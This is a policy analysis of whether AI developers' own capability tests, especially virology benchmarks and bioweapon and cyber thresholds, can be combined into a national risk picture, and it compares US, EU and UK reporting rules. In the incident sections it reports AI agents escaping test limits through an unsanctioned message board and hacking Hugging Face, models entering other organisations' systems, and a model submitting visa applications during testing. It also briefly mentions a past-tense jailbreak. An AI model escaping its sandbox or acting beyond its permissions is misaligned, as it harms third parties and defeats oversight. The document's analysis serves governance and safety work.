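# Can AI Developers' Own Safety Tests Be Combined into a Credible National Risk Picture?

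## What developers report and what a national risk estimate needs

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, test each new model for abilities that could help someone cause mass harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. They run most of these tests and publish the results themselves. A national risk picture, by contrast, is a single account of which AI harms a country could face, how likely they are and how large they could be. Governments already keep such accounts for floods and pandemics. For AI, developers' results are among the main evidence a government has, but it is unclear whether they can support a national account.

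Suppose three developers each report that their newest model passed its tests for biological weapons, and a minister asks how much danger the country is in. A pass means that the model did not show a dangerous ability, or showed too little of it to fail. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of current practice from the developers' industry body, describes several ways to reach that finding. One developer may have compared its model with an older one that it already considered safe, and found the new one no better at biology. Another may have asked experts which skill would-be attackers lack most, perhaps hands-on laboratory work, and found that the model could not supply it. The third may have had novices rehearse part of an attack, some with the model and some without, and seen little difference. The three passes therefore mean different things,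 and none is a probability or is specific to the minister's country.

### From a test score to a safety judgement

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which here means abilities that could help cause serious harm. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave this test to Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it scored 0.58, while human experts had averaged 0.221. (Many developers use "system card" to mean a model report, in which they publish their test results and safety judgement.) On two longer tasks about designing the whole process of acquiring a pathogen, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It did much worse at designing DNA fragments that would evade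 screening by gene-synthesis companies and still assemble into a virus, meeting every criterion for only one of ten pathogens.

Anthropic concluded from this and other evidence that the model may cross a safety threshold, a level of capability at which a developer commits to extra precautions. This threshold, CB-1, is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a chemical or biological weapon that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, has a "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks. A model meets it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems with no human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only the goal.

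These thresholds are described in words, and no score determines whether a model has met them. Anthropic concedes that it is hard to be fully confident either way about CB-1, and treats the model as having met the threshold to be cautious. It then judges that its safeguards reduce the catastrophic risk to "low, but still not negligible". A reader could not use that judgement, though it may well be sensible, to calculate how the risk compares with that of a pandemic, or with another developer's "low". The policies behind the reports have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 9 per cent for its method of modelling risk, and objected that the developer asks for a plausible route to severe harm without estimating how probable or how large the harm would be.

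Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and extra training. Anthropic took several of its scores from a version of the model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since a refusal counts as a wrong answer and hides what the model knows. It had also just updated its set-up for the virology test so that newer models could use their full reasoning settings. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 under the old set-up, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 under the new one. Anthropic sees no meaningful difference in these numbers, and it is probably right, but the order of two models from the same developer still flipped. The problem is likely to be worse between companies. The Frontier Model Forum warns that developers may run and score the same benchmark, or standard test, inconsistently.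 It adds that a model that fails a test with today's tools may pass it with next year's.

### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers faced a version of the minister's question long before AI developers did. Before 1992, US insurers estimated hurricane losses from their own past claims. When Hurricane Andrew hit Florida that year, modelling firms projected insured losses of up to $13 billion, but insurers who relied on claims history did not believe them. Insured losses reached $15.5 billion and helped to bankrupt several of those insurers, according to the *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The industry then turned to catastrophe models, which simulate possible disasters and estimate the cost of each.

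Such a model has four parts, illustrated here with one simulated hurricane and one house. The hazard part gives the storm a track, a strength and a yearly probability, and calculates the wind speed at the house. The exposure part describes the property at risk, including its address, timber frame and insured value, say $300,000. The vulnerability part converts wind speed into damage. If a gust of 120 miles an hour destroys a fifth of such a house on average, the damage is $60,000. The financial part applies the insurance terms, so with a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays $50,000. Damage varies a good deal, even between neighbouring houses in the same wind, so modellers put a spread around the average, as Oasis LMF's *Modelling methodology* explains.

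The computer repeats this for every property and every event in a large catalogue. The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025) states that these models cover tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events and are not a forecasting tool. Five invented events are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, each event can happen at most once a year, and the events are independent.

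| Simulated event | Yearly probability | Loss if it happens ($m) | Probability × loss ($m) | Yearly chance of an event at least this costly |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe hurricane | 0.2% | 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.2% |
| Earthquake | 0.5% | 600 | 3.0 | 0.7% |
| Moderate hurricane | 1.3% | 200 | 2.6 | 2.0% |
| River flood | 3.0% | 80 | 2.4 | 4.9% |
| Hailstorm | 10.0% | 10 | 1.0 | 14.4% |

The fourth column adds up to $11 million, the average annual loss. A modeller would get the same figure by simulating, say, 10,000 years, adding up all the losses and dividing by 10,000. The average is useful for setting a premium, but it describes any actual year poorly because none of the five events happens in about 86 years out of 100.

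The last column, plotted against the size of the loss, gives the exceedance curve. Each entry is the chance that this event or a costlier one occurs, which is one minus the chance that none of them does. For the earthquake that is 1 − (0.998 × 0.995), or about 0.7 per cent. Insurers often express the yearly chance as a return period, so a loss with a 2 per cent chance is called a 50-year loss, though two could come in consecutive years. A second version of the curve shows the total of all losses in a year. In this example, the chance that a single event costs more than $85 million is 2.0 per cent, but the chance that the year's total exceeds that amount is nearer 2.3 per cent, because a flood and a hailstorm together cost $90 million.

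### The same four parts for AI

In such a model, a developer's test result belongs to the hazard component but covers only a small part of it. A capability score is a bit like a reading of sea temperature, which helps forecasters estimate how strong a hurricane could become but doesn't help much in estimating whether one will arrive. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes capabilities as sources of risk, not risks in themselves. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and a virology score measures neither.

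The hazard also depends on who might want to do harm, which models they can reach and what could stop them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applies a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI that separates the deployment environment, the source of the threat and the capability that enables it. Capability tests mainly measure the last of these. Access can differ even when capability does not. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos.

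Developers test their safeguards, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical way around those of Fable 5.1. But a test before release gives only a limited indication of how long safeguards will hold against people who keep trying. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which just putting a harmful request into the past tense got it past a model's safety training. Some dangers also arise only when models from different developers are used together. The Frontier Model Forum describes an attacker who uses one model for ideas and another for the practical details, when neither could do the whole job. Both developers might accurately report that their models passed, yet miss this combined risk.

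A deeper difficulty is compiling the event catalogue. Hurricane modellers know what kind of event they are modelling, but Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that AI analysts cannot yet list the events to which they would attach probabilities. The paper divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has imagined, and a model can include only the first two. In the table above, leaving out the severe hurricane would cut the average annual loss from $11 million to $9 million, which might pass unnoticed, but it would also cut the worst loss from $1 billion to $600 million.

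Exposure and vulnerability lie almost entirely outside the developer's view. Exposure would be the people, hospitals, power grids and software that an attack could reach, and vulnerability would be how badly each would suffer: how fast laboratories could identify a new pathogen, say, or how many water companies had patched their systems. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that benchmarks leave out such obstacles as restricted access to dangerous materials. On these matters a government should know more than any developer, or at least be better placed to find out. (Insurers' own exposure records are often poor, too.)

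The financial terms matter less to a minister than to an insurer, because the country bears the whole loss however the contracts divide it. Insured losses can be much smaller than total losses. Insurance covered 31 per cent of the $380 billion that weather and climate events cost worldwide in 2023, according to figures from the broker Aon quoted by the NAIC. For AI, it is not even settled who would bear the losses. Bengio and colleagues find it unclear how far existing liability law can deal with harms from AI, many of which fall on third parties.

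Adding up developers' judgements can also mislead because some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. If three developers take turns releasing models, each slightly more dangerous than the last, each can truthfully report a small addition while the total risk climbs. A national risk estimate needs to measure that total against a baseline that stays fixed across releases. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists how to combine evaluations with usage data, incident reports and trials on human users as an unsolved question.

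### Five uses of a national risk picture

Not every decision needs all four parts. A risk model can be good enough for one purpose and inadequate for another, as Jackson and colleagues stress, so it helps to separate what a government might want the picture for. In rising order of demand:

1. Ranking hazards. To decide whether biology or cybersecurity should get the next team of analysts, a government needs only the order. If every probability in the table were three times too high, the average loss would be badly wrong and the ranking would stay the same. An error in one hazard alone is more troublesome. Halve the earthquake's probability and it drops from the largest contributor to the average loss to the fourth largest.

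2. Spotting trends. Here the government needs the same measurement, repeated in the same way. A constant error cancels out, but a change of test or of elicitation can look like a change in the world. A test on which all the models score near the maximum can no longer show growth.

3. Triggering action at a threshold. A constant error no longer cancels, because the line stays where it is. Jackson and colleagues suggest that this use may call for cautious, upper-bound estimates. Many current methods cover a few selected scenarios and so tend to give a lower bound, which is the wrong way round.

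4. Planning a response. Officials who stockpile vaccines or rehearse a blackout need to know how the harm would unfold, where, and on what scale. That takes exposure and vulnerability as well as hazard. The probability can stay rough.

5. Estimating probability and loss. This takes everything: the full catalogue, all the parts and the links between them. The links can matter a great deal. If an attack has two steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of both is 1 per cent when they are independent and 10 per cent when they always succeed or fail together. Jackson and colleagues think that AI capabilities are probably highly correlated across the steps of an attack, while most current models assume independence.

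The order is a rule of thumb, because a rough plan for a familiar kind of attack may well be easier to make than a precise ranking of two hazards that nobody has seen.

### What would make the picture credible

A national risk picture can be useful without being credible. It seems reasonable to call one credible if an outsider can reproduce it, its uncertainty is stated, and later events could show it to be wrong.

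Someone with only the public version of Claude could not reproduce the virology score, because that version has safeguards that the tested one lacked. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without the usual training against harmful requests, but it ran most of the evaluations in-house. The judgement drawn from the scores is harder to reproduce than the scores themselves, because it rests partly on expert opinion. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of Anthropic's conclusions on chemical and biological risk, encouraged the company to develop new tests with third parties and to conduct independent risk assessments.

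Anthropic gives 95 per cent confidence intervals for its virology scores. These show how much a score might vary from trial to trial, but not whether a high score means that a novice could do more harm. In a national risk estimate, this second uncertainty will usually be larger, and a range that reflects it might span several orders of magnitude. Even a range that wide would be useful, because a minister told that the risk is "between one in a thousand and one in ten a year" could at least ask what would narrow it.

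The last test is the hardest for AI. Verisk, a company that builds catastrophe models, checks every component against data from historical events, and Hurricane Andrew gave early modellers a public result to compare with their estimates. (Even that result depends on the accounting. The NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)* puts Andrew's insured losses at $20 billion, not $15.5 billion.) The AI catastrophes that governments most fear have not happened, and risk estimates are meant to help prevent them, so there are no comparable events to check against. Jackson and colleagues propose partial substitutes, such as validating single components or checking whether the conclusions survive changes in the inputs. Those checks can reveal that a model is fragile, but a model could pass them and still be wrong. A risk picture could also include predictions of smaller, more common events, such as the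 number of AI-assisted break-ins at hospitals next year, so that its errors could be found before a disaster. That would need better records than exist now, because near misses and precursors are poorly documented.

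## What governments receive from developers today

Near misses are hard to find in official records partly because governments hear about different ones. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board. They then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California requires developers to report serious incidents, but its officials said this one fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities. In the UK, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows that the chair of the science committee had to ask the AI minister which reporting requirements applied. The US federal government started building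 a reporting system only in October.

Test results reach governments just as unevenly. California and the EU mostly receive documents that developers write, while the US and UK governments rely more on their own tests of models, when developers allow them.

### California and the states that followed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on disclosure by developers. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. The largest developers must include in that report a summary of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

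Developers still choose the tests. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that a company must follow its published plan but the law sets no minimum standard for that plan, so a company with a weak plan can comply in full. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the basic design, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that companies hold much of the expertise. On this view, the law's first purpose is to produce evidence for later policy. That is reasonable, but the evidence is hard to combine when each company produces it in its own way.

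SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models, often before anyone outside the company can try them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from this use. These confidential summaries may matter more to a national risk picture than the published reports, because the models involved are often the most capable that exist and staff sometimes use versions without the public safeguards.

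Quarterly summaries can arrive too late, however. Anthropic was using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model publicly on 7 April. Those six weeks could easily fall between two summaries, and the office would then first learn of such a model from the news. Delaney and colleagues propose instead that a developer write a report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

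They also propose a common template that covers means, motive and opportunity for two threats: a model that misbehaves on its own and an employee who misuses or steals one. For a misbehaving model, evidence of means would include its scores on software engineering and AI research tests. Evidence of motive would include how it behaves when testers give it a staged chance to do wrong, and opportunity would cover its permissions and the monitoring around it. With common headings, an analyst could see where two companies had measured different things, though their tests would still not be equivalent.

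The internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know. The office or the attorney general may pass reports of safety incidents to the federal government, after considering trade secrets and security. The same section of the law does not expressly permit them to share the summaries, which a national analyst would probably want more than the incident reports.

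Incident reports come closest to having a standard form. The developer gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description in plain words, and whether it involved internal use. The form has no field for how bad the incident could have been. The developer must file the report within 15 days of discovering the incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

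From 1 January 2027, the office must also produce a yearly report with anonymous, aggregated information. The official listing for this report, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, limits it to critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The report will not include evaluation results or the findings of the internal-use summaries. With so few large developers and such a high threshold, the first totals may well be close to zero. That could mean that the industry is safe, or that the threshold excludes most of what matters.

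The Hugging Face incident suggests the second explanation. SB 53 counts the loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which is probably why a break-in at a software company did not qualify. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four similar incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. GovAI recommends that governments require developers to report such near misses, including those during training and testing, and that independent investigators examine the serious ones.

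New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by a Washington think tank, finds that all three states rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's law, the RAISE Act, has substantially the same text as California's on frameworks and internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues. This overlap spares developers some work, but if all three states receive the same account from a developer, they still have only one measurement. An incident reported to more than one state could also be counted more than once. Unless the states give each incident a shared reference number, anyone who adds up their anonymous totals can't remove the duplicates.

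California may soon require more from developers. On 18 November 2026 it released recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline safety standards. Developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and report a wider range of incidents. The state could also order an emergency shutdown and limit AI systems that design their own successors. These are still proposals, but *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes two laws that Newsom has already signed. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence.

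State-set standards would improve comparability the most. Wider incident reporting would also help, but it would interrupt the yearly series almost as soon as the series began. If the count rose from one to thirty in the year the definition changed, nobody could tell from the totals how much of the increase was real. The state could avoid this by publishing counts under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

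### The European model report

The EU receives the most complete single document from developers. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI send a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, before putting a high-risk model on the market. The Code is voluntary, but it offers a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means.

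The model report covers how the developer has used the model and expects it to be used, including any role in building, overseeing or testing other models. It also describes the security measures. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of harm, which makes their reports closer to a catastrophe model than anything California receives. However, they may express those estimates in words, so the AI Office could receive "low" from one company and a percentage from another.

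Whether EU law fully covers internal use is less clear. Delaney and colleagues find that the AI Act doesn't explicitly include it, although several provisions of the Code suggest that it is covered. For example, signatories must assess whether a model could automate AI research, and they must protect against sabotage or theft by the model itself.

Signatories report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. The authorities learned of the Hugging Face incident this way. But GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons across the industry. OpenAI's own account could therefore remain the main evidence, even though the company has an obvious interest in how the incident is described.

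The Commission can request more information under the AI Act and can evaluate a model itself. The public sees much less, since signatories publish a summary of a model report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The reports are not addressed to national governments, so a government that wanted a national risk picture would depend on what the AI Office chose to share.

### The US federal government

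The federal government receives less paperwork from developers but has more direct access to their models, at least for cybersecurity. Executive Order 14409, issued in June 2026, tells national security agencies to build classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities. A model that reaches a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers to give it access to the model for up to 30 days before they first release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get early access.

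This arrangement could make results easier to combine. If the agencies run the same benchmarks in the same way on every developer's model, they can compare the models directly, which no reader of the published reports can do. However, the results cover only one hazard, and few people can check them. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves no outside experts to catch errors. It recommends bringing in federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision.

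The civilian side is weaker. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) is the Commerce Department body that tests new models for safety. It was called CAISI until recently, when President Trump adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports that CAISSI has stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. CAISSI has no permanent leader. One director lasted days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Its budget is $10 million a year.

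Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry. Others think that closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be true, but outsiders can't judge whether the findings have changed because no results have been published. The federal government has had testing agreements with developers since May 2026 and a testing framework since August, but it has not published the framework. In car safety, by contrast, federal researchers run crash tests, analyse the results themselves and share the data with the public.

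The White House has relied mostly on voluntary promises. On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed an accord with four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

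It also gives the government little new information. The auditors and internal teams report to the company's board, as Mascellino describes, and the administration hasn't explained how it will monitor compliance. The auditors check whether the controls work, so even a published audit would provide little information about how dangerous the model would be without them. In the catastrophe model, it would help assess one part of the hazard, the safeguards.

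The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by the same day, in the wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Hiring an auditor by New Year's Eve is not the same as having an audit. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish. (Some developers already host outside assessors inside the company.)

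Incident reports may become more useful. In October, the president's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the order to an Anthropic model that, according to a State Department spokesman, submitted visa applications during testing. Emil Michael, a defence official and one of the task force's leaders, is to build a system to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards).

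The president's science advisers will also write a study of AI risk for the task force, covering cyberattacks and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models. This is the closest thing to a national risk picture that Washington has planned. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has made no new rules. The advisers may therefore have to work with whatever CAISSI, the intelligence agencies and the companies are willing to share.

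### Who would test under the three bills

Three serious proposals in Congress would replace developers' promises with legal duties. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ on who would do the testing (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Proposal | Who would test | What would follow from the tests |
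|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models would have to meet government standards before internal or external deployment |

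For a national estimate, the SAFE AI approach looks strongest. One group of evaluators could run the same tests at each company, and they would see models before the company's staff started using them. Independent organisations could do this too, but only if the regulator made them use common methods. If developers could choose and pay their own tester, they would have some reason to prefer a lenient one. But government testers are exposed to the political pressure that critics fear at CAISSI, and a rival organisation might notice what they had missed or left out.

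Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although emergency powers would start almost immediately. Even if Congress passed the draft in January 2027, regular evaluations might not begin until July 2028.

None of the bills would override stronger state laws. That is a change for FRONTIER, whose original July 2026 version was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Developers might therefore have to file federal reports in addition to those they already send to states. SB 53 could reduce this overlap by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal rule on incident reporting, even if that rule doesn't require a report to the state. In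 that case, developers would save effort, but California would receive the reports only if the federal government shared them.

### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has testing expertise but isn't a regulator, and it sees unreleased models only when developers cooperate. Its budget is about eight times CAISSI's, and it publishes some of its test results.

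*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The government has no statutory power to obtain access to a model and no power to halt a deployment. No law obliges developers to report incidents, supply safety evidence before release or accept independent checks on their claims. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute's assessment of a model differs from the company's. An independent test would be most valuable in those cases, but a developer that expected an unwelcome result could delay access.

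Most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the UK's direct reach, so enforcing any statutory powers might depend on how much those developers wanted to sell in Britain. The institute can test open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, without permission, but it usually gets them at the same time as any attacker.

The government has not committed to new powers. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee in September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

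### Which pieces each government holds

The evidence now sits in several places, in forms that don't match.

| Government | Test results | Internal use | Incidents | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Developers' published model reports | Confidential summaries, roughly every three months | Mandatory, above a high threshold | Model reports, and yearly incident totals from 2027 |
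| New York and Illinois | Disclosures under similar laws | Summaries in New York, as in California | Mandatory | Developers' safety frameworks, with redactions |
| EU | A model report from each signatory, with a risk estimate | Partly covered in the model report | Serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Summaries where necessary |
| US federal government | Classified cyber tests and CAISSI's unpublished work | No regular report | Early-warning system in preparation | Very little |
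| United Kingdom | The AI Security Institute's own tests, where it has access | What developers choose to share | What developers choose to share | Some of the institute's results |

None of these governments gets exposure or vulnerability data from developers, so each has to supply those data itself. The office that receives the AI reports may not be the one that knows how many hospitals run outdated software.

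There are good reasons for much of the secrecy. A published cyber benchmark would show attackers which abilities the government considers dangerous, and developers could train their models on the questions. Delaney and colleagues warn that details of a company's defences against insiders could help a malicious employee evade them. Confidentiality may also make developers more candid, since a safety team will probably write more frankly about a failed safeguard for six officials than for the newspapers. GovAI suggests trial arrangements to protect companies that report early and honestly.

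The drawback is that outsiders can't check the work, and one government can't easily combine its evidence with another's. The federal agencies may know how well a model can break into a power grid, while California knows how the developer's staff are using it, and perhaps nobody knows both. Some of this is avoidable. Delaney and colleagues would put the material on insiders in a confidential annex and make most of the material on model misbehaviour suitable for a public summary. The national security agencies could similarly keep their test questions secret but publish the number of models tested, the share that reached the threshold and the date of any change to the threshold. Without that date, readers couldn't tell whether a jump in the number of covered models meant that AI had become more dangerous or just that the threshold had changed.

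## One hazard in several developers' reports

Readers of the published reports face the same difficulty, even when two developers test for the same danger in the same month. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a model report that covers help with biological weapons. Anthropic's report is on Claude Mythos 5.1, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

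| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help to people with basic technical training in making a known weapon | High: meaningful help to novices in creating a known severe threat |
| Upper threshold | CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon | Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completing the whole engineering cycle without humans |
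| Tests | Virology questions, long planning tasks, DNA design to evade screening | Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, four of biological design |
| Refusal training | Removed for several tests, including virology | In place for the laboratory tests, removed for further runs of some design tests |
| Tools and attempts | Full reasoning settings and repeated trials for virology | Tools described for design tests; neither tools nor attempts stated for virology |
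| Human comparison in virology | Average expert | 80th-percentile expert |
| Conclusion | Treated as CB-1, short of CB-2 | Treated as High, short of Critical |

The two companies agree more in their conclusions than in their methods. Both think their model might help a beginner with a known weapon but would not help enough with creating a new one. A government that only wanted to rank hazards could use this agreement. But the judgements are not fully independent, because both companies rely partly on the same virology test, and a flaw in it would mislead them both.

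The lower thresholds are close in meaning, but the upper ones differ. Suppose a model could save a skilled virologist months of work but could not do the virologist's job. It might meet OpenAI's definition of Critical but fall short of CB-2. Anthropic has also updated its own threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons since its previous report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Anyone who compares Anthropic's judgements over time therefore has to check which definition applied.

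OpenAI's label covers both chemical and biological weapons, but the tests behind it are biological. The company prioritizes biology because the potential harm is greater, and uses the results as indicators for both. An analyst could not get a separate estimate for chemical weapons from these scores.

### One virology test, five scores

The Virology Capabilities Test offers the best chance of a direct comparison. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, supplies the test's 322 questions. Both companies report results, though OpenAI calls the test "Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology". Each question describes a laboratory problem and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one.

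Because of this marking rule, the models may be better than the experts by a smaller margin than "58 against 22" suggests. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75 per cent of the time, independently, would get the whole question right only 24 per cent of the time, close to the 22.1 per cent that 36 virology experts averaged. At 90 per cent per statement, the score would be 59 per cent, close to what the best models score.

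| Model | Tester | Treatment of refusals | Score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Refusal training removed | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Counted as wrong | 55.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Counted as right | 63.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | SecureBio | Left out | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | Left out | about 61% |

Claude Mythos 5.1 scores higher than GPT-6 Astra if refusals count as wrong, lower if they count as right, and the same on SecureBio's figure. OpenAI counts refusals as right to get a cautious upper bound on how many questions the model could answer correctly.

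A reader can correct for some of this. The gap between OpenAI's two scores implies that the model refused about 7.3 per cent of the questions. Leaving those out gives 55.8 ÷ 0.927, or about 60.2 per cent, which is the figure to set beside SecureBio's 57.8. The remaining 2.4 points have no obvious explanation. SecureBio tested a pre-release version, and its prompts or tools may have differed from OpenAI's. (No whole number of correct answers out of 322 gives OpenAI's exact figure of 55.78 per cent, so it is presumably an average over several attempts.)

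Leaving out refusals also means assuming that the refused questions were typical. They probably weren't, since a model trained to refuse dangerous requests would be most likely to refuse the most dangerous questions, which may be harder or easier than the rest. OpenAI's run shows only that the model would have scored between 55.8 and 63.1 per cent if it had answered every question. Anthropic's 58 per cent falls inside that range, so the test can't be used to rank the two models. Both scored far above the average expert, however refusals are counted.

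The result of another OpenAI test depends on how refusals are counted. The test has 60 multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the know-how that people usually pick up by working in a laboratory. GPT-6 Astra got 38 right and 6 wrong, and refused 16. Its score is 63 per cent if refusals count as wrong, 86 per cent if they are excluded and 90 per cent if they count as right. OpenAI's threshold is 80 per cent, so the model would have appeared to fall short if the company had published only the first figure.

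The choice of rule does not change the result of either of the other two laboratory tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 41 to 45 per cent on one, below the threshold of 54 per cent, and 48 to 63 per cent on the other, above the threshold of 36 per cent.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) suggests how much the set-up can affect results. SecureBio tested four variants of the same underlying model with different safeguards, leaving out refusals and averaging over at least ten runs. The variants scored between about 59 and 62 per cent on the virology test. That spread is as large as the improvement over GPT-6 Astra, roughly three points. An analyst who compared one variant from each generation could find a clear trend or almost none, depending on the variants chosen.

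### Differences that rescoring cannot remove

Most of the tests in the two reports have no common scale. OpenAI's laboratory tests measure whether a model can find out why an experiment failed, while Anthropic's long tasks measure whether it can plan the whole process of acquiring a pathogen. A model could be good at one and poor at the other. Statistical methods can link two tests that measure related abilities, but only if several models have taken both.

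Even two tests of nearly the same ability can be hard to compare. In Anthropic's screening-evasion test, Claude Mythos 5.1 fully succeeded for only one of ten pathogens. On SecureBio's test of screening evasion, a version of GPT-6 Astra without refusal training averaged 0.728. SecureBio gives partial credit, so a model can score that high with few fully successful responses. GPT-6 Astra produced the first response SecureBio had seen earn full credit on both of its criteria, and SecureBio's experts doubted that even that one would work in practice. Nobody can tell from these summary results alone which model is better at evading screening.

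Differences in elicitation are even harder to correct for, because nobody knows what a model would have done with more help. OpenAI acknowledges that its tests give a lower bound on capability, and that extra training, longer runs or different tools might reveal more. When two developers each publish a lower bound, the higher one may come from the developer that tried harder to draw out its model's capabilities.

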